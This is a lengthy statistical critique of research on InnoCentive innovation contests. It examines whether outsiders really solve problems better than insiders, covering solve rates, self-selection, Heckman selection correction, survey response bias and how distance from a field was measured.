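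Topcu and colleagues' account is plausible, but they do not show how many contests it applies to. Their only source is a 1997 law review article on the Act, written well before Congress gave all federal agencies authority to run prize competitions. The Act also doesn't stop an agency from counting its entries. A federal contest may therefore have a reliable total but no record of how many entrants were outsiders.

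Contests that the Act doesn't cover, including InnoCentive's, often have the same gap. To compare two groups, organizers have to record the same characteristic at more than one stage, and they may do this for some characteristics but not others. *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition*, an account of a contest to predict maize yields, reports that 128 teams registered and 30 submitted a working model. One-person teams were 62% of those that registered but only 30% of those that submitted, so about 11% of people working alone submitted a model, compared with about 43% of larger teams. The organizers recorded registrants' countries and types of employer but no other demographic information, so a similar comparison of, say, plant scientists and programmers probably isn't possible.

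## Checking which problems were posted and how many were solved

Even a win rate with the right denominator covers only the problems that firms chose to post. The firms' own specialists had failed to solve most of these problems. Firms also had to be able to explain them in a few pages, reveal them to strangers and judge the answers against clear criteria. Both conditions affect how outsiders compare with insiders.

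### Problems that specialists had already solved

A firm with a chemistry problem normally gives it to its own chemists first. If they solve it, the problem never reaches a contest, and nobody records the insiders' success. Doug Corrigan, a solver profiled on the blog of Wazoku, which bought InnoCentive in 2020, says that a problem would not have become a challenge if experts in the field could easily have solved it.

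Suppose a firm has 1,000 research problems. Its own specialists solve 900 of them, and it posts the other 100. Contest entrants solve 30 of those. Outsiders solve 20, and insiders who work elsewhere solve ten.

- outsiders' share of the contest solutions: 20 ÷ 30 = 67%
- outsiders' share of all solutions: 20 ÷ 930 = 2%

The 67% misleads anyone who wants to know who solves problems in the field, because it leaves out 900 solutions by insiders. The 2% is a little unfair to outsiders, because it counts a routine problem the same as one the firm had given up on.

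The second figure depends almost entirely on the 900, and the InnoCentive studies do not give the equivalent number for the 26 firms. In the example, outsiders would have produced half of all solutions only if the firm's specialists had solved ten problems.

A company's earlier failure to solve a problem also makes insiders look worse within the contest. *Crowdsourcing*, a set of slides by former InnoCentive chief executive Dwayne Spradlin, gives an example. The drug company Roche and its partners had spent 15 years looking for a better way to measure clinical specimens as they passed through a chemistry analyzer. Roche posted the problem, received 113 proposals and had its solution in 60 days. The proposals included every approach Roche had already tried. The people who sent those were presumably thinking much as Roche's specialists had, and they could not win because Roche knew the approaches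 did not work. On a new problem, one of them might have won. Spradlin does not give anyone's field, so the case shows how the effect could arise but not how large it is.

It isn't clear how many of InnoCentive's 166 problems were leftovers of this kind. Jeppesen and Lakhani say that firms had already tried to solve most of them, but don't give a number. They add that firms may have picked problems they considered unimportant to their strategy or thought outsiders were likely to solve. In Burke's article, Lakhani advises laboratory heads to post both problems they are stuck on and low-priority ones they want off their list. Specialists may never have tried very hard on the low-priority ones, so insiders should do better on those.

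### Problems that suit a crowd

Management researchers call a firm's search for answers outside the fields it knows distant search. In *Crowdsourcing As A Solution To Distant Search*, Afuah and Tucci (2012) argue that crowdsourcing can turn distant search into local search. The firm does not have to explore an unfamiliar field if someone who already works there looks at the problem. They say this works only under certain circumstances, which depend on the problem, the knowledge it requires, the crowd and the solutions the firm would have to evaluate. Looking back on their argument in *Reflections on the 2022 AMR Decade Award*, Afuah and Tucci (2023) still write of remarkable solutions to "some problems".

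The InnoCentive survey fits this account. Among the winners, 72.5% had based their solutions at least partly on existing ones, and 55% had drawn on their own earlier work. The losers gave similar answers, so building on existing work was common among entrants and does not explain who won. But it suggests that broadcast search works best when someone already has most of the answer. A winner can therefore come from outside the problem's field and still start very close to the solution, as Harrison did with his clock.

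*Closed or open innovation* (Felin and Zenger, 2014) compares ways of organizing research by their communication channels, incentives and property rights. On all three counts, InnoCentive's contests suited some problems much better than others. Solvers worked from a short written statement, earned nothing unless they won, and had to hand over their rights if they did. The contests would have been a poor fit for a problem that called for months of discussion with the firm's scientists, or for one that needed an expensive laboratory and offered only a small chance of a prize.

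Zenger and Jackson Nickerson argued that markets suit problems that can be divided into separate parts. Jeppesen and Lakhani build on this, saying that a firm must be able to state the problem clearly and set criteria for a solution before it can use a market. They point out that a well-defined part can still be very hard. In Burke's article, Edward Jung, the founder of an invention company, says that someone who wants to build a Boeing 787 could ask the public for a more efficient way of modulating turbine blades, but should not ask it to invent an airplane. Andrew Serazin of the Gates Foundation warns in the same article that being this specific is not easy in health and biomedicine.

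Secrecy also keeps some problems from being posted. Lakhani and colleagues expect many organizations to avoid posting problems for fear of revealing their research programs, and Spradlin lists trade secrecy among the things a firm should consider before choosing a contest. A firm's most valuable problems may therefore be the least likely to appear on a public website.

So by the time an outsider sees a problem, the seeker's scientists have already done part of the work by noticing it, separating it from the rest of their project, and writing a test for a solution. Lifshitz-Assaf, Tushman and Lakhani (2018), in *A Study of NASA Scientists Shows How to Overcome Barriers*, found that the NASA staff who most resisted open contests thought of themselves as problem solvers and did not want to frame problems for other people to solve. An outsider who wins has shown that they can solve a problem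 that specialists have framed. Their win is weaker evidence about fields where people still disagree about what the problems are, such as AI safety.

### The solve rate and its spread

The seekers paid at least one award for 49 of the 166 problems, a solve rate of 29.5%. Lakhani and colleagues break this rate down by discipline. The last column gives 95% intervals, calculated from their counts with the standard Wilson method, which show roughly which underlying rates are compatible with each result.

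| Discipline | Posted | Solved | Solve rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 71 | 22 | 31% | 21–42% |
| Formulation | 27 | 8 | 30% | 16–48% |
| Analytical chemistry | 16 | 1 | 6% | 1–28% |
| Polymers | 13 | 1 | 8% | 1–33% |
| Biochemistry | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% |
| Biology | 7 | 5 | 71% | 36–92% |
| Molecular biology | 7 | 2 | 29% | 8–64% |
| Four smaller groups | 14 | 10 | 71% | 45–88% |
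| All | 166 | 49 | 29.5% | 23–37% |

The solve rate probably varied by discipline, since a chi-squared test on all eleven gives a p-value of roughly 0.001. Most of these groups are too small to say much about individually. If every problem had had a 29.5% chance of being solved, a group of 11 would still have had no solutions about one time in 50. One result that unlikely would not be very surprising among eleven disciplines, but several of the results are about as unlikely.

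Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes the problems are independent. The list includes 1-bromo-6-fluoronaphthalene and 2-bromo-6-fluoronaphthalene, both from British laboratories and each with a $45,000 prize. A chemist who could make one would have had a good start on the other.

Solve rates by field also depend on how the problems are labeled. Biology has one of the best solve rates and biochemistry the worst, but the two fields overlap, and their combined rate is 5 of 18 (28%), almost the same as the overall rate. The rate for all the life sciences is 10 of 30 (33%), compared with 39 of 136 (29%) for chemistry and the applied sciences. The biology and biochemistry problems also differed in ways unrelated to the field. Five of the seven biology problems asked only for a solution on paper, compared with three of the 11 in biochemistry, and the average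 prize in biology was less than half as large. The gap between the two solve rates therefore isn't good evidence that crowds are good at biology and bad at biochemistry.

The analytical chemistry problems drew more attention than the synthesis problems. On average, 314 people opened each one and 13 submitted something, compared with 223 and nine for synthesis. Yet the seekers paid for only one solution in 16 analytical chemistry problems.

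A solve rate also gives every problem the same weight, even when the tasks and rewards differ greatly. One posting offered $90,000 for an efficient synthesis of a thiabicyclo ethyl ester. Another offered $2,000 for a written plan, with references, for making what appears to be the same compound.

The solved problems were probably also among the easier ones. In the draft's regression on 132 problems, those with longer deadlines were less likely to be solved (p = 0.002), and Lakhani and colleagues treat deadline length as the seeker's estimate of a problem's complexity. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that many problems went unsolved because firms had not divided them up properly or had conceived them in a way that allowed no solution. But some may simply have been too hard, or their prizes too small.

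### Which problems outsiders entered

The spread in solve rates complicates the main finding on outsiders. The published averages imply that about 820 of the roughly 1,640 submissions went to problems that nobody solved, so those submissions lost whatever the entrant's field. About 9% of submissions to the other problems won. A person's chance of winning therefore depended heavily on which problem they picked.

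Suppose outsiders and insiders are equally good at solving any given problem, but outsiders send 60% of their submissions to problems that somebody solves and insiders send 45%. If each submission to one of those problems has a 9.2% chance of winning, outsiders will win 5.5% of the time and insiders 4.1%. The outsiders' win rate is a third higher because more of their submissions go to problems that get solved, and the only skill this might reflect is choosing problems.

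Jeppesen and Lakhani's equation for winning cannot rule this out, because it has no variable for the problem's discipline, prize or difficulty. The 2006 draft controls for reduction to practice when it predicts who wins, but not for discipline.

This probably does not explain the whole finding. The win rate roughly doubled from one end of the distance scale to the other, so people at the far end would have had to send twice as large a share of their submissions to problems that somebody solved. A smaller difference could still explain part of the effect, which was close to the threshold of significance. The best check would be to compare people who worked on the same problem, but the survey is not well suited to that. It averages only three or four respondents per problem, includes fewer than 40 winners, and overrepresents solved problems.

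### The missing comparison with ordinary research

Whether 29.5% is a good result depends on what the firms could have done instead. Lakhani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data to compare it with how often ordinary research solves similar problems. They consider the result noteworthy because many of the laboratories had already failed to solve these problems.

This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks 29.5% is low, but it doesn't show that broadcasting works better than the alternatives. A second group of specialists, given the same problems, the same prize money and an average of five and a half months, might also have solved some of them. Nobody knows whether they would have solved 10% or 50%. Spradlin claims on his slides that solve rates for contests have been "well above" those for traditional research, but he gives no figures.

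Lifshitz-Assaf and her colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They followed 14 strategic problems that NASA's Space Life Sciences Directorate gave both to its own experts and to open platforms. The platforms solved three fairly quickly, including one in three months that was a breakthrough in predicting dangerous solar storms. That is 21%, but with only 14 problems, the result is compatible with InnoCentive's rate and with much higher or lower ones. They do not report how many of the 14 NASA's own experts solved in the same period, so readers cannot compare the two success rates.

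### Who decides that a problem is solved

Lakhani and colleagues count a problem as solved if the seeker paid an award. This is easy to check, but it depends on the seeker's decision, and a seeker might have refused every entry for reasons unrelated to quality, such as losing interest in the project. The researchers left out two cases in which the winner's employer refused to give up its rights to the solution.

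Counting payments as successes can also overstate success. In a few of InnoCentive's contests, the seeker paid several people for partial solutions and combined those solutions. A firm that pays for a solution may also never use it. At NASA, implementing outside solutions proved harder than getting them, partly because some of the directorate's scientists and engineers resisted. Spradlin defines an innovation as an invention that somebody has successfully implemented, so by his definition a solve rate measures a stage before innovation.

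When comparing outsiders with insiders, the kind of solution a seeker prefers matters more than how strict the seeker is. If a firm rejects good and bad entries at random, both groups lose equally. Jeppesen and Lakhani worried that firms would prefer solutions unlike their own failed attempts. The Roche case shows that this preference need not be a prejudice, because Roche had good reason to reject approaches it had already tried. Outsiders were less likely to submit those approaches.

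ESMT Berlin's *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing* describes a study of how 922 organizations responded to 105,127 suggestions from outside contributors. When organizations had a large pool of suggestions, they concentrated on familiar ones and filtered out more distant knowledge. If InnoCentive's seekers did the same, outsiders' win rates would understate the quality of their solutions. But a suggestion box is different from a contest with published criteria, and the average InnoCentive problem drew only ten submissions, so seekers had less reason to skim. The bias could run in either direction. Independent scientists could test for it by grading the entries without knowing what the firm had already tried.

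### Solve rates since 2005

InnoCentive and its later owner have published much higher solve rates than the study's 29.5%. These figures come from companies that sell contests, and no figure is accompanied by a list of problems like the one in the 2006 draft.

The Rockefeller Foundation posted ten problems on InnoCentive between 2006 and 2009, and NonProfit PRO's *The Rockefeller Foundation and InnoCentive Renew Partnership* gives their success rate as 80%, which would be eight of the ten. InnoCentive (2013) announced that nearly 75% of the hundreds of public challenges that had closed in the past year "paid out a cash award", a much higher share than in earlier years. By about 2014 the figure was 85% for "premium" challenges, the company's standard public contests. UKM's *InnoCentive*, a Malaysian university's page of company statistics, gives this figure, and The GovLab, a research group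 that studies governance, repeated it. The most recent announcement, Wazoku (2025), says the platform has solved more than 2,500 challenges "at a success rate of 80%". *Innocentive brand returns as global crowdsourcing marks 25 years* (Knowles, 2025) reports the same rate, but it is trade press coverage of that announcement and adds no independent support.

Only the 2013 announcement defines success. Its definition, that an award was paid, is the same one the researchers used. The definition does not seem to have changed between 2005 and 2013, but the kinds of contest changed. All 166 problems in the study asked for a working solution, either on paper or in the laboratory. InnoCentive later added "ideation" challenges, which ask for ideas. According to Wazoku's *Types of Challenges*, these guarantee an award to at least one solver, while in the two older types the seeker has to pay only if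 an entry meets all the criteria.

If success means that somebody got paid, ideation challenges have a 100% success rate by design. In one challenge described in Burke's article, entrants were asked what people do not yet know that would help to cure type 1 diabetes. Harvard paid $2,500 to each of 12 winners, including a patient, an undergraduate and a human resources representative. This may have been a good way to collect research questions, but it did not produce a cure, and it should not be averaged with challenges that ask for a two-step synthesis.

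Guaranteed awards probably do not explain the whole increase. If the older types of contest had still succeeded 29.5% of the time, about 65% of all challenges would have had to be ideation challenges to raise the average to 75%. InnoCentive does not say what share were ideation challenges, or whether the 75% figure includes them.

Partial payments may also have helped. In an announcement on Wazoku's blog, NASA's Johnson Space Center describes "full and partial" awards for three of its challenges, and a partial award is still a cash award. InnoCentive (2016) also reported a "significant diversification" of challenge subjects in recent years.

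The company may also have become better at its job. In the 2006 draft, firms that had already posted several problems were somewhat more likely to get the next one solved (p = 0.096), and Lakhani and colleagues suggest that these firms were learning which problems to choose and how to describe them. That would benefit seekers, but the solve rate would then have risen because firms were posting more suitable problems, and the increase would not show that the crowd had become better at solving them.

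The later totals are hard to reconcile. If 80% is the success rate for the platform's whole history, 2,500 solved challenges means about 3,125 posted. The statistics from about 2014 give more than 2,000 external challenges and more than 1,500 awards. Even if each award had gone to a different challenge, solvers would have had to solve about 1,000 of the next 1,125, or 89%. But the original study found about 1.5 awards for each solved problem. At that ratio, 1,500 awards would mean about 980 solved challenges by 2014, so solvers would have had to solve more than 1,500 of the next 1,125, which is impossible. The totals are rounded down, and Wazoku may be including contests that firms ran among their own employees. The 80% may also describe recent years only. Wazoku does not say what its figures cover, and the categories have changed again since it introduced "prize" and "scouting" challenges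 in June 2023. For a solve rate with a known definition, 49 out of 166 is the better figure to use, along with its dates.

The company's website now features another 80% figure, which is easy to mistake for a solve rate. Innocentive, as the company now writes its name, says that in more than 80% of its successful solutions, the winner did not match the hiring profile of the organization that posted the problem. It also says that 70% of its ideas come from outside the problem's field or industry. The 80% is a share of wins, and the 70% seems to be a share of ideas, whether or not they won. Neither is a win rate for outsiders. A winner who doesn't match the hiring profile also isn't necessarily an outsider, since a retired chemist who solves a chemistry problem might not match it.

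## Checking who chose to enter and who answered the survey

Firms chose which problems to post, and solvers chose which ones to attempt. Win rates at InnoCentive therefore cover only people who chose to enter, and the figures on expertise distance cover only the third of them who gave usable survey answers. Selection at either entry or survey response could make outsiders look better or worse than they are.

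### How self-selection can favor outsiders

Suppose 1,000 insiders and 99,000 outsiders hear about a contest. Insiders find it easy to try, so 300 of them enter. Most outsiders don't know where to start, and the only ones who enter are the 99 who see a match with something they already know.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hear about the contest | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Enter | 300 | 99 |
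| Succeed | 30 | 12 |
| Successes per entry | 10% | 12% |
| Successes per head | 3% | 0.012% |

Outsiders win more often per entry, but insiders succeed about 250 times as often per person, counting those who didn't enter. As with the birdsong callers, the outsiders' win rate per entry is high because most outsiders, here 98,901 people, did not enter.

The rate per head is also limited because it counts people who never tried as failures, and some of them might have succeeded if they had tried.

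The outsiders in the example may have held themselves to a higher standard before entering, but a different mix of entrants could also explain their higher win rate. Suppose people enter whenever their chance of success is at least 5%, and every entrant has a chance of either 5% or 20%. If 200 insiders have the lower chance and 100 have the higher, they will have 30 successes on average. If 52 outsiders have the lower chance and 47 have the higher, they will average 12. The win rates differ, even though both groups used the same cutoff, because a larger share of the outsiders have the higher chance. This could easily happen if insiders can usually think of something plausible, while outsiders tend to have either a method that fits or nothing at all.

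Research on discrimination faces the same problem. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces the popular outcome test to the economist Gary Becker. Under this test, a higher repayment rate among minority borrowers than among white borrowers is evidence that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard. But repayment rates can also differ because the two groups have different mixes of good and bad risks, even if lenders apply one standard to everybody. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that such differences in risk can make the test misleading in practice. Comparing the win rates of outsiders and insiders carries the same risk, except that the entrants select themselves.

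The InnoCentive survey gives a little evidence of how choosy submitters were. Lakhani and colleagues asked submitters to rate reasons for entering from 1 (not true at all) to 7 (very true). Already knowing how to get the solution averaged 3.70 among winners and 3.75 among losers, so winners were no more likely to have started with the answer. But losers gave more weight to being told about the challenge by InnoCentive (3.80, compared with 2.80 for winners). This fits the view that people who need prompting have weaker ideas. The researchers did not break these ratings down by distance, so the ratings don't show whether outsiders were choosier than insiders.

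### How the selection correction works

Jeppesen and Lakhani tried to remove this bias with a selection correction. Economists developed the method for problems like the main example in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger 2021), which is estimating how education affects married women's wages. Researchers see wages only for women who work, and women with little education who take a job tend to be the ones who expect good pay. Their average wage therefore overstates what women with little education could earn in general, so education seems to matter less than it does. At InnoCentive, expertise in the problem's field corresponds to education and winning to wages.

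The version of the correction for yes-or-no outcomes has four steps:

1. The entry equation gives each downloader a score *s* based on measured characteristics. The person submits if *s* + *u* is above zero, where *u* stands for everything the researchers did not measure.
2. The winning equation gives each submitter a score *w*, and the person wins if *w* + *v* is above zero. Here *v* stands for the unmeasured influences on winning.
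3. The model links the two equations by letting *u* and *v* have a correlation, *ρ*. If a good idea makes people more likely both to submit and to win, *ρ* is positive. If *ρ* is zero, there is nothing to correct.
4. Among people who submit, *v* averages *ρ* × *φ*(*s*) ÷ *Φ*(*s*), where *φ*(*s*) is the height of the bell curve at *s* and *Φ*(*s*) is the predicted chance of submitting. The correction allows for this amount when it estimates what the measured characteristics contribute.

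The fraction in the last step is largest for people who looked unlikely to submit. If someone with a predicted chance of 0.1% submits anyway, something unmeasured, such as having already solved a similar problem, must have pushed them strongly toward submitting. This push averages 3.37 standard deviations for such people, compared with 1.16 for submitters whose predicted chance was 30%. If the push also helps people win, it explains more of the unlikely submitters' success.

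The method can work well when its assumptions hold. In *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, Freedman and Sekhon (2010) simulated 500 samples of 1,000 people, about 64% of whom selected themselves into the data. The true effect was 0.75. The average estimate was 0.73 when they ignored selection and 0.75 when they estimated both equations jointly. A popular shortcut, estimating one equation and then the other, gave 0.82, which was worse than no correction. Jeppesen and Lakhani probably used the joint method, because their table includes a test that the standard software prints with it. But Freedman and Sekhon also warn that such software can stop before it finds the best estimate.

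To estimate *ρ* convincingly, researchers need a variable that affects whether people enter but has no direct effect on whether they win. Suppose InnoCentive had failed to email a random half of its solvers about a problem. Those solvers would have been less likely to enter, but missing an email doesn't make a solution worse. If the few who entered anyway won more often than entrants who got the email, this would suggest that the unmeasured factors that lead people to enter also help them win.

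Without such a variable, the estimate depends on assuming that *u* and *v* have a particular bell-shaped joint distribution. The manual for Stata's *heckprobit* command, which fits this model, warns that the coefficients then "have no structural interpretation". *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need such a variable, and notes that the standard estimates can perform poorly without one.

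Researchers also can't meet the requirement just by leaving a variable out of the winning equation. Cook and colleagues warn that if the variable does affect winning, the corrected estimates can be worse than the uncorrected ones. This weakness is common in the management literature. In *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, Wolfolds and Siegel (2019) looked at 165 relevant papers in leading strategy and organization journals and found that only 54 claimed to have a valid variable of this kind.

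### The variables that appear only in the entry equation

Four variables in the InnoCentive study appear in the entry equation and not in the winning equation.

| Variable | Coefficient for entry (standard error) | Possible direct link to winning |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the award (log) | −0.158 (0.032) | Firms may offer more for harder problems |
| Reduction to practice | −0.264 (0.069) | An experiment can fail where a plan on paper would pass |
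| Problem statements opened before | 0.078 (0.008) | People who look at more problems may choose better |
| Anglo-Saxon name | −0.055 (0.060) | None obvious, but little effect on entry either |

Jeppesen and Lakhani's own explanation of their results makes the first two variables suspect. They found that larger awards and a reduction-to-practice requirement both discouraged entry, and explain that the two variables "could be considered proxies for problem difficulty". This is sensible, since a bigger prize would not normally put people off. But a proxy for difficulty should also be related to the chance of winning, and the correction assumes that these variables affect only entry.

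These two variables may, however, be poor proxies for difficulty, in which case leaving them out does less harm. Neither clearly predicted which problems got solved. In the 2006 draft, Lakhani and colleagues did include reduction to practice when predicting who won, and its coefficient was positive (0.330) but far from significant. The standard error was 0.446, though, so the result is compatible with the requirement cutting a submitter's odds of winning by about 40% or more than tripling them.

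The number of problem statements a person had already opened is the strongest predictor of entry, but it has a similar weakness. Jeppesen and Lakhani included it because a solver may look at several statements before picking a suitable one. But someone who picks the best match from 20 problems should have a better chance of winning than someone who picks from two. Ethnicity is less likely to affect winning directly, since the judging was blind, but it hardly affected entry, so it can't help much with the correction. None of the four variables is clearly a valid choice.

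### Why the correction cannot test the main worry

A more basic problem is that expertise distance is missing from the entry equation, because only submitters rated it.

*Sample selection bias and Heckman models in strategic management research* (Certo, Busenbark and colleagues, 2016) explains that sample selection biases the estimated effect of a variable only if that variable helps to predict who enters the sample. The worry about outsiders is that distance affects who enters, and we can't tell from the InnoCentive data whether it does.

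In the invented contest, a correct entry equation would estimate a 30% chance of entering for insiders and 0.1% for outsiders. An equation without any measure of expertise would estimate 0.4% for everyone, so the correction would be the same for both groups. The equation for winning would then attribute the whole gap between 12% and 10% to being an outsider. With the correct entry equation, a *ρ* of only about 0.05 would eliminate the outsiders' advantage, and a higher *ρ* would give insiders the advantage.

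The entry equation does include whether the problem's discipline matched a solver's listed interests. This match may capture a little of the effect of distance, but its correlation with distance among the survey respondents was only −0.097.

Jeppesen and Lakhani defend the two-equation model by citing a highly significant test of whether *ρ* is zero. Certo and colleagues caution that a significant correction term does not by itself show that selection biased the results. It also doesn't show that the correction removed whatever bias there was.

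### An implausible result

The published coefficients imply an implausibly high chance of winning. For a person with the average respondent's characteristics, the winning equation gives a score of about 0.21, which corresponds to a 58% chance (derived from the table, like the other figures here). In this model, that is the chance that a randomly chosen downloader with those characteristics would win if made to submit. Only 12% of the respondents and 6% of all submitters had actually won.

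Jeppesen and Lakhani seem to have calculated their effects this way. The same arithmetic puts women's advantage at about 24 percentage points, close to the published 23.4. It also explains the size of the published effect of distance, 3.3 points per step.

A strongly negative *ρ* reconciles 58% with 12% in the model. The table gives a correction term of −0.825, which probably corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.68, because Stata estimates a transformed version of the correlation. Taken literally, this means that the unmeasured things that made people submit also made them much less likely to win, and that the downloaders who held back would have done better than those who submitted. The usual story is the opposite, that people enter when they have a good idea. Jeppesen and Lakhani do not discuss the negative sign, which also conflicts with their suggestion that women entered only when they were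 very confident of winning.

The doubtful entry-only variables could produce this result. If hard problems put people off and defeat most who try, people with low entry scores will win less often when they submit. Since the winning equation contains no measure of difficulty, the model can account for this only by making *ρ* negative. The same thing would happen if people who had looked at many problems chose better ones. This explanation is a guess, but the 58% is a good reason not to quote the 3.3 and 23.4 as effects on a real submitter's chances.

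None of this overturns the finding about distance. That finding doesn't depend on the correction, since the 2006 draft and Lakhani's thesis found a positive coefficient without one. But the correction does little to protect the finding from selection bias, so it is safest to treat it as an uncorrected comparison among submitters who answered a survey.

Cook and colleagues suggest a better check for studies without a valid entry-only variable. Researchers can set *ρ* to several plausible values, instead of estimating it, and see how much the result changes. Jeppesen and Lakhani do not report a check of this kind.

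### Who counted as having entered

The entry equation also seems to count only the 320 survey respondents as having submitted a solution. In the table, this outcome averages 0.025 across the 12,786 downloaders, which is 320 people. Counting all 993 submitters would have given an average of 0.078. The table also lists 12,466 people as not selected, which is everyone except the 320. The other 673 submitters therefore seem to be recorded as not having submitted.

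Jeppesen and Lakhani appear to count only the 320 survey respondents as entrants, not all 993 submitters. They do not say so, but another published figure supports this inference from the tables. Women were 15.6% of the downloaders and 10% of the respondents, which implies a correlation of −0.025 between being a woman and entering, the same value the table gives. Counting all submitters would have given about −0.034.

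If the inference is right, the entry equation predicts who both submitted a solution and answered the survey. Respondents differed from other submitters on three of the four entry-only variables. On average, they had opened more earlier problem statements (9.9 compared with 6.0) and their problems carried smaller awards ($18,429 compared with $23,526). Their problems also required reduction to practice less often (30% compared with 46%). Some of these variables' apparent effect on entering is therefore probably an effect on answering the survey.

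Wiggins and Gould discuss a similar case in *Determining the sample for a Heckman model*, on Stata's website. A researcher had data on 9,962 Russian women, of whom 1,109 worked but had no usable earnings figure. Wiggins and Gould explain that a model could in principle count these women as working, with earnings unknown. The software instead leaves them out, which is harmless only if their earnings are missing at random. Neither approach counts them as not working, which is the equivalent of how the 673 submitters seem to have been treated.

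### Who answered the survey

In the InnoCentive survey, about 64% of winners gave usable answers, compared with 30% of other submitters. The win rate was therefore 12% among respondents but 6% among all submitters, so quoting 12% as a submitter's chance of success overstates it by a factor of two.

A higher response rate among winners does not by itself bias a comparison of outsiders' and insiders' odds of winning. If winning outsiders and winning insiders are equally likely to reply, and losing outsiders and losing insiders are too, the survey overstates both groups' odds by the same factor. The comparison is biased when winning changes the response rate by a different factor for outsiders than for insiders.

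Suppose 500 outsiders and 500 insiders submit solutions, and 30 in each group win. Among winners, 64% of each group reply to the survey. Among losers, 25% of outsiders and 35% of insiders reply, perhaps because a failed attempt in someone else's field is easier to forget. The win rate among respondents will be 14% for outsiders and just over 10% for insiders, although the true rate is 6% for both. If losing insiders were less likely to reply than losing outsiders, insiders would appear more successful instead.

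Jeppesen and Lakhani checked for this kind of bias by testing whether winning affected the response rate differently for women and men, and found no significant difference (p = 0.329). They could not repeat the test for distance because they had no ratings from people who didn't reply. They used the match between a solver's interests and the problem's discipline instead, and again found no significant difference (p = 0.386).

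These tests were sensible but weak. The match has a correlation of only −0.097 with distance, making it a poor substitute, so the survey could have badly overrepresented winning outsiders without the test detecting it. With so few winners, a test can also miss a large bias even when it uses the right variable. For example, the test for sex did not detect that women's lead over men was much larger among respondents than among all submitters.

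In their published paper, Lakhani and colleagues report highly significant differences between respondents and non-respondents in both award values and problem types. Their earlier draft reported no significant differences in either, so it should not be cited as evidence that the respondents were typical.

### Which submissions people described

The survey recorded one submission per person, choosing a winning one if there was any, so people who entered often had more chances to count as winners. Suppose every submission has a 6% chance of winning, however far the problem is from the submitter's field. One group submits once each, always inside their own field, and 6% of them win. Another group submits three times each, always at the boundary of their field, and 17% of them win at least once. The survey would then show that winners tend to be further from their field than non-winners, even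 though distance had no effect on a submission's chance of winning.

This would matter at InnoCentive only if frequent submitters ranged further from their own fields. They may have done so after running out of suitable problems there. But the same tendency could also weaken the finding, because the latest submission from someone who never won may be further from their field than their earlier ones. A better analysis would include every submission and record how many each person had made.

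The survey also covered some kinds of problem better than others.

| | 93 problems covered | 73 problems not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40% | 16% |
| Average award | $24,918 | $35,767 |
| Required reduction to practice | 44% | 75% |
| Average number who opened the problem | 307 | 157 |
| Average number of submissions | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Much of this gap is to be expected. A problem with 15 submissions is more likely to include someone who answers a survey than a problem with four, and a solved problem has at least one winner, and winners were more likely to reply. The 93 problems also account for most of the activity on the site, with about 84% of all submissions.

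Still, the results come mainly from the cheaper problems that needed no laboratory work. Although 58% of the posted problems required reduction to practice, only 30% of respondents were describing one that did. An outsider with a good idea can write it up almost anywhere, but may not have the equipment to show that it works. The finding is therefore less certain for problems that require experiments.

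### When self-selection is what the organizer wants

A contest organizer could answer much of this criticism by saying that broadcast search is supposed to work through self-selection, because the organizer can't know in advance which of 99,000 outsiders has a relevant method. In their conclusion, Jeppesen and Lakhani similarly suggest that open broadcasting lets people find problems to which they can apply solutions they have already developed elsewhere. They draw on the sociologist Neil McLaughlin's idea of optimal marginality, a position far enough from a field to escape its habits but close enough to have access to its knowledge and resources.

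An organizer deciding whether to read entries from outsiders needs to know how often those entries succeed, not why. In the invented contest, about one in eight entries from outsiders succeeds, compared with one in ten from insiders. Restricting the contest to insiders would save the organizer from reading 99 entries but would lose 12 of the 42 solutions. The win rate among entrants is the right figure for this decision, even if self-selection explains all of the outsiders' advantage. It has to cover all entrants, though, not just those who answered a survey.

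But the win rate holds only while the same kinds of people keep entering. Suppose the organizer reads that outsiders do better and runs a campaign that raises their entries from 99 to 990. If the 891 new entrants each have a 1% chance, they will add about nine solutions, and the outsiders' win rate will fall from 12% to about 2%. The campaign may still be worthwhile if solutions are valuable and entries are quick to judge, but the organizer will have to read about 100 new entries for each extra solution, rather than the eight or so that the original win rate suggests.

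The success rate among entrants shouldn't be used to advise an outsider chosen at random. The 12% success rate for outsiders at chemistry problems describes people who had already recognized a match. It may be a reasonable starting point for a biologist who has read the problem and seen that a familiar method fits, but in the example, the figure for a biologist who has only heard that outsiders do well is about one in 8,000.

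## Checking how distance from the field was measured

Even with a complete record of who entered and who won, someone has to classify the entrants as insiders or outsiders. At InnoCentive, submitters classified themselves by answering one survey question, and most would already have known whether they had won.

### The survey question

The seven-point scale that Jeppesen and Lakhani used had labels only at 1 (inside the field), 4 (at its boundary) and 7 (outside it). A biochemist and an astronomer could therefore both truthfully answer 7 about a problem in polymer chemistry. Because the survey doesn't distinguish a neighboring field from a remote one, it can't show whether Lakhani is right to say in Government Executive that more distant fields are better.

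The answers also depend on how broadly people define their own fields. Suppose two chemists have each spent 20 years making indoles, a family of ring-shaped molecules, and both try to make a pyridine, which belongs to another family. One considers her field to be organic synthesis and answers 1, while the other considers his to be indole chemistry and answers 4. They know the same things, but their ratings differ by three points, about six times the gap between the average ratings of winners and losers.

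If people differ at random in how narrowly they define their fields, the survey will tend to understate the effect of distance, because random errors weaken a real trend. It would be more serious if people who define their fields narrowly also win more often for some other reason. For example, the best specialists may be more aware of what they don't know, and so put more problems outside their field. Distance would then predict winning even if outsiders had no advantage. The survey offers no direct support for this. Specialists would presumably list few interests, but respondents who listed fewer interests gave slightly lower distance ratings (the correlation between number of interests and distance was 0.156).

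Knowing the result could also have changed the ratings, in either direction. A winner might like the idea of having solved a problem in someone else's field, or might decide that the problem must have been in their own field after all. A loser might explain a failure by saying that the problem was never really in their field. If only nine of the roughly 38 winners rated their problem two steps further away because they had won, that would account for nearly the whole gap between winners and losers. Later studies that ask the same question after the result have the same weakness.

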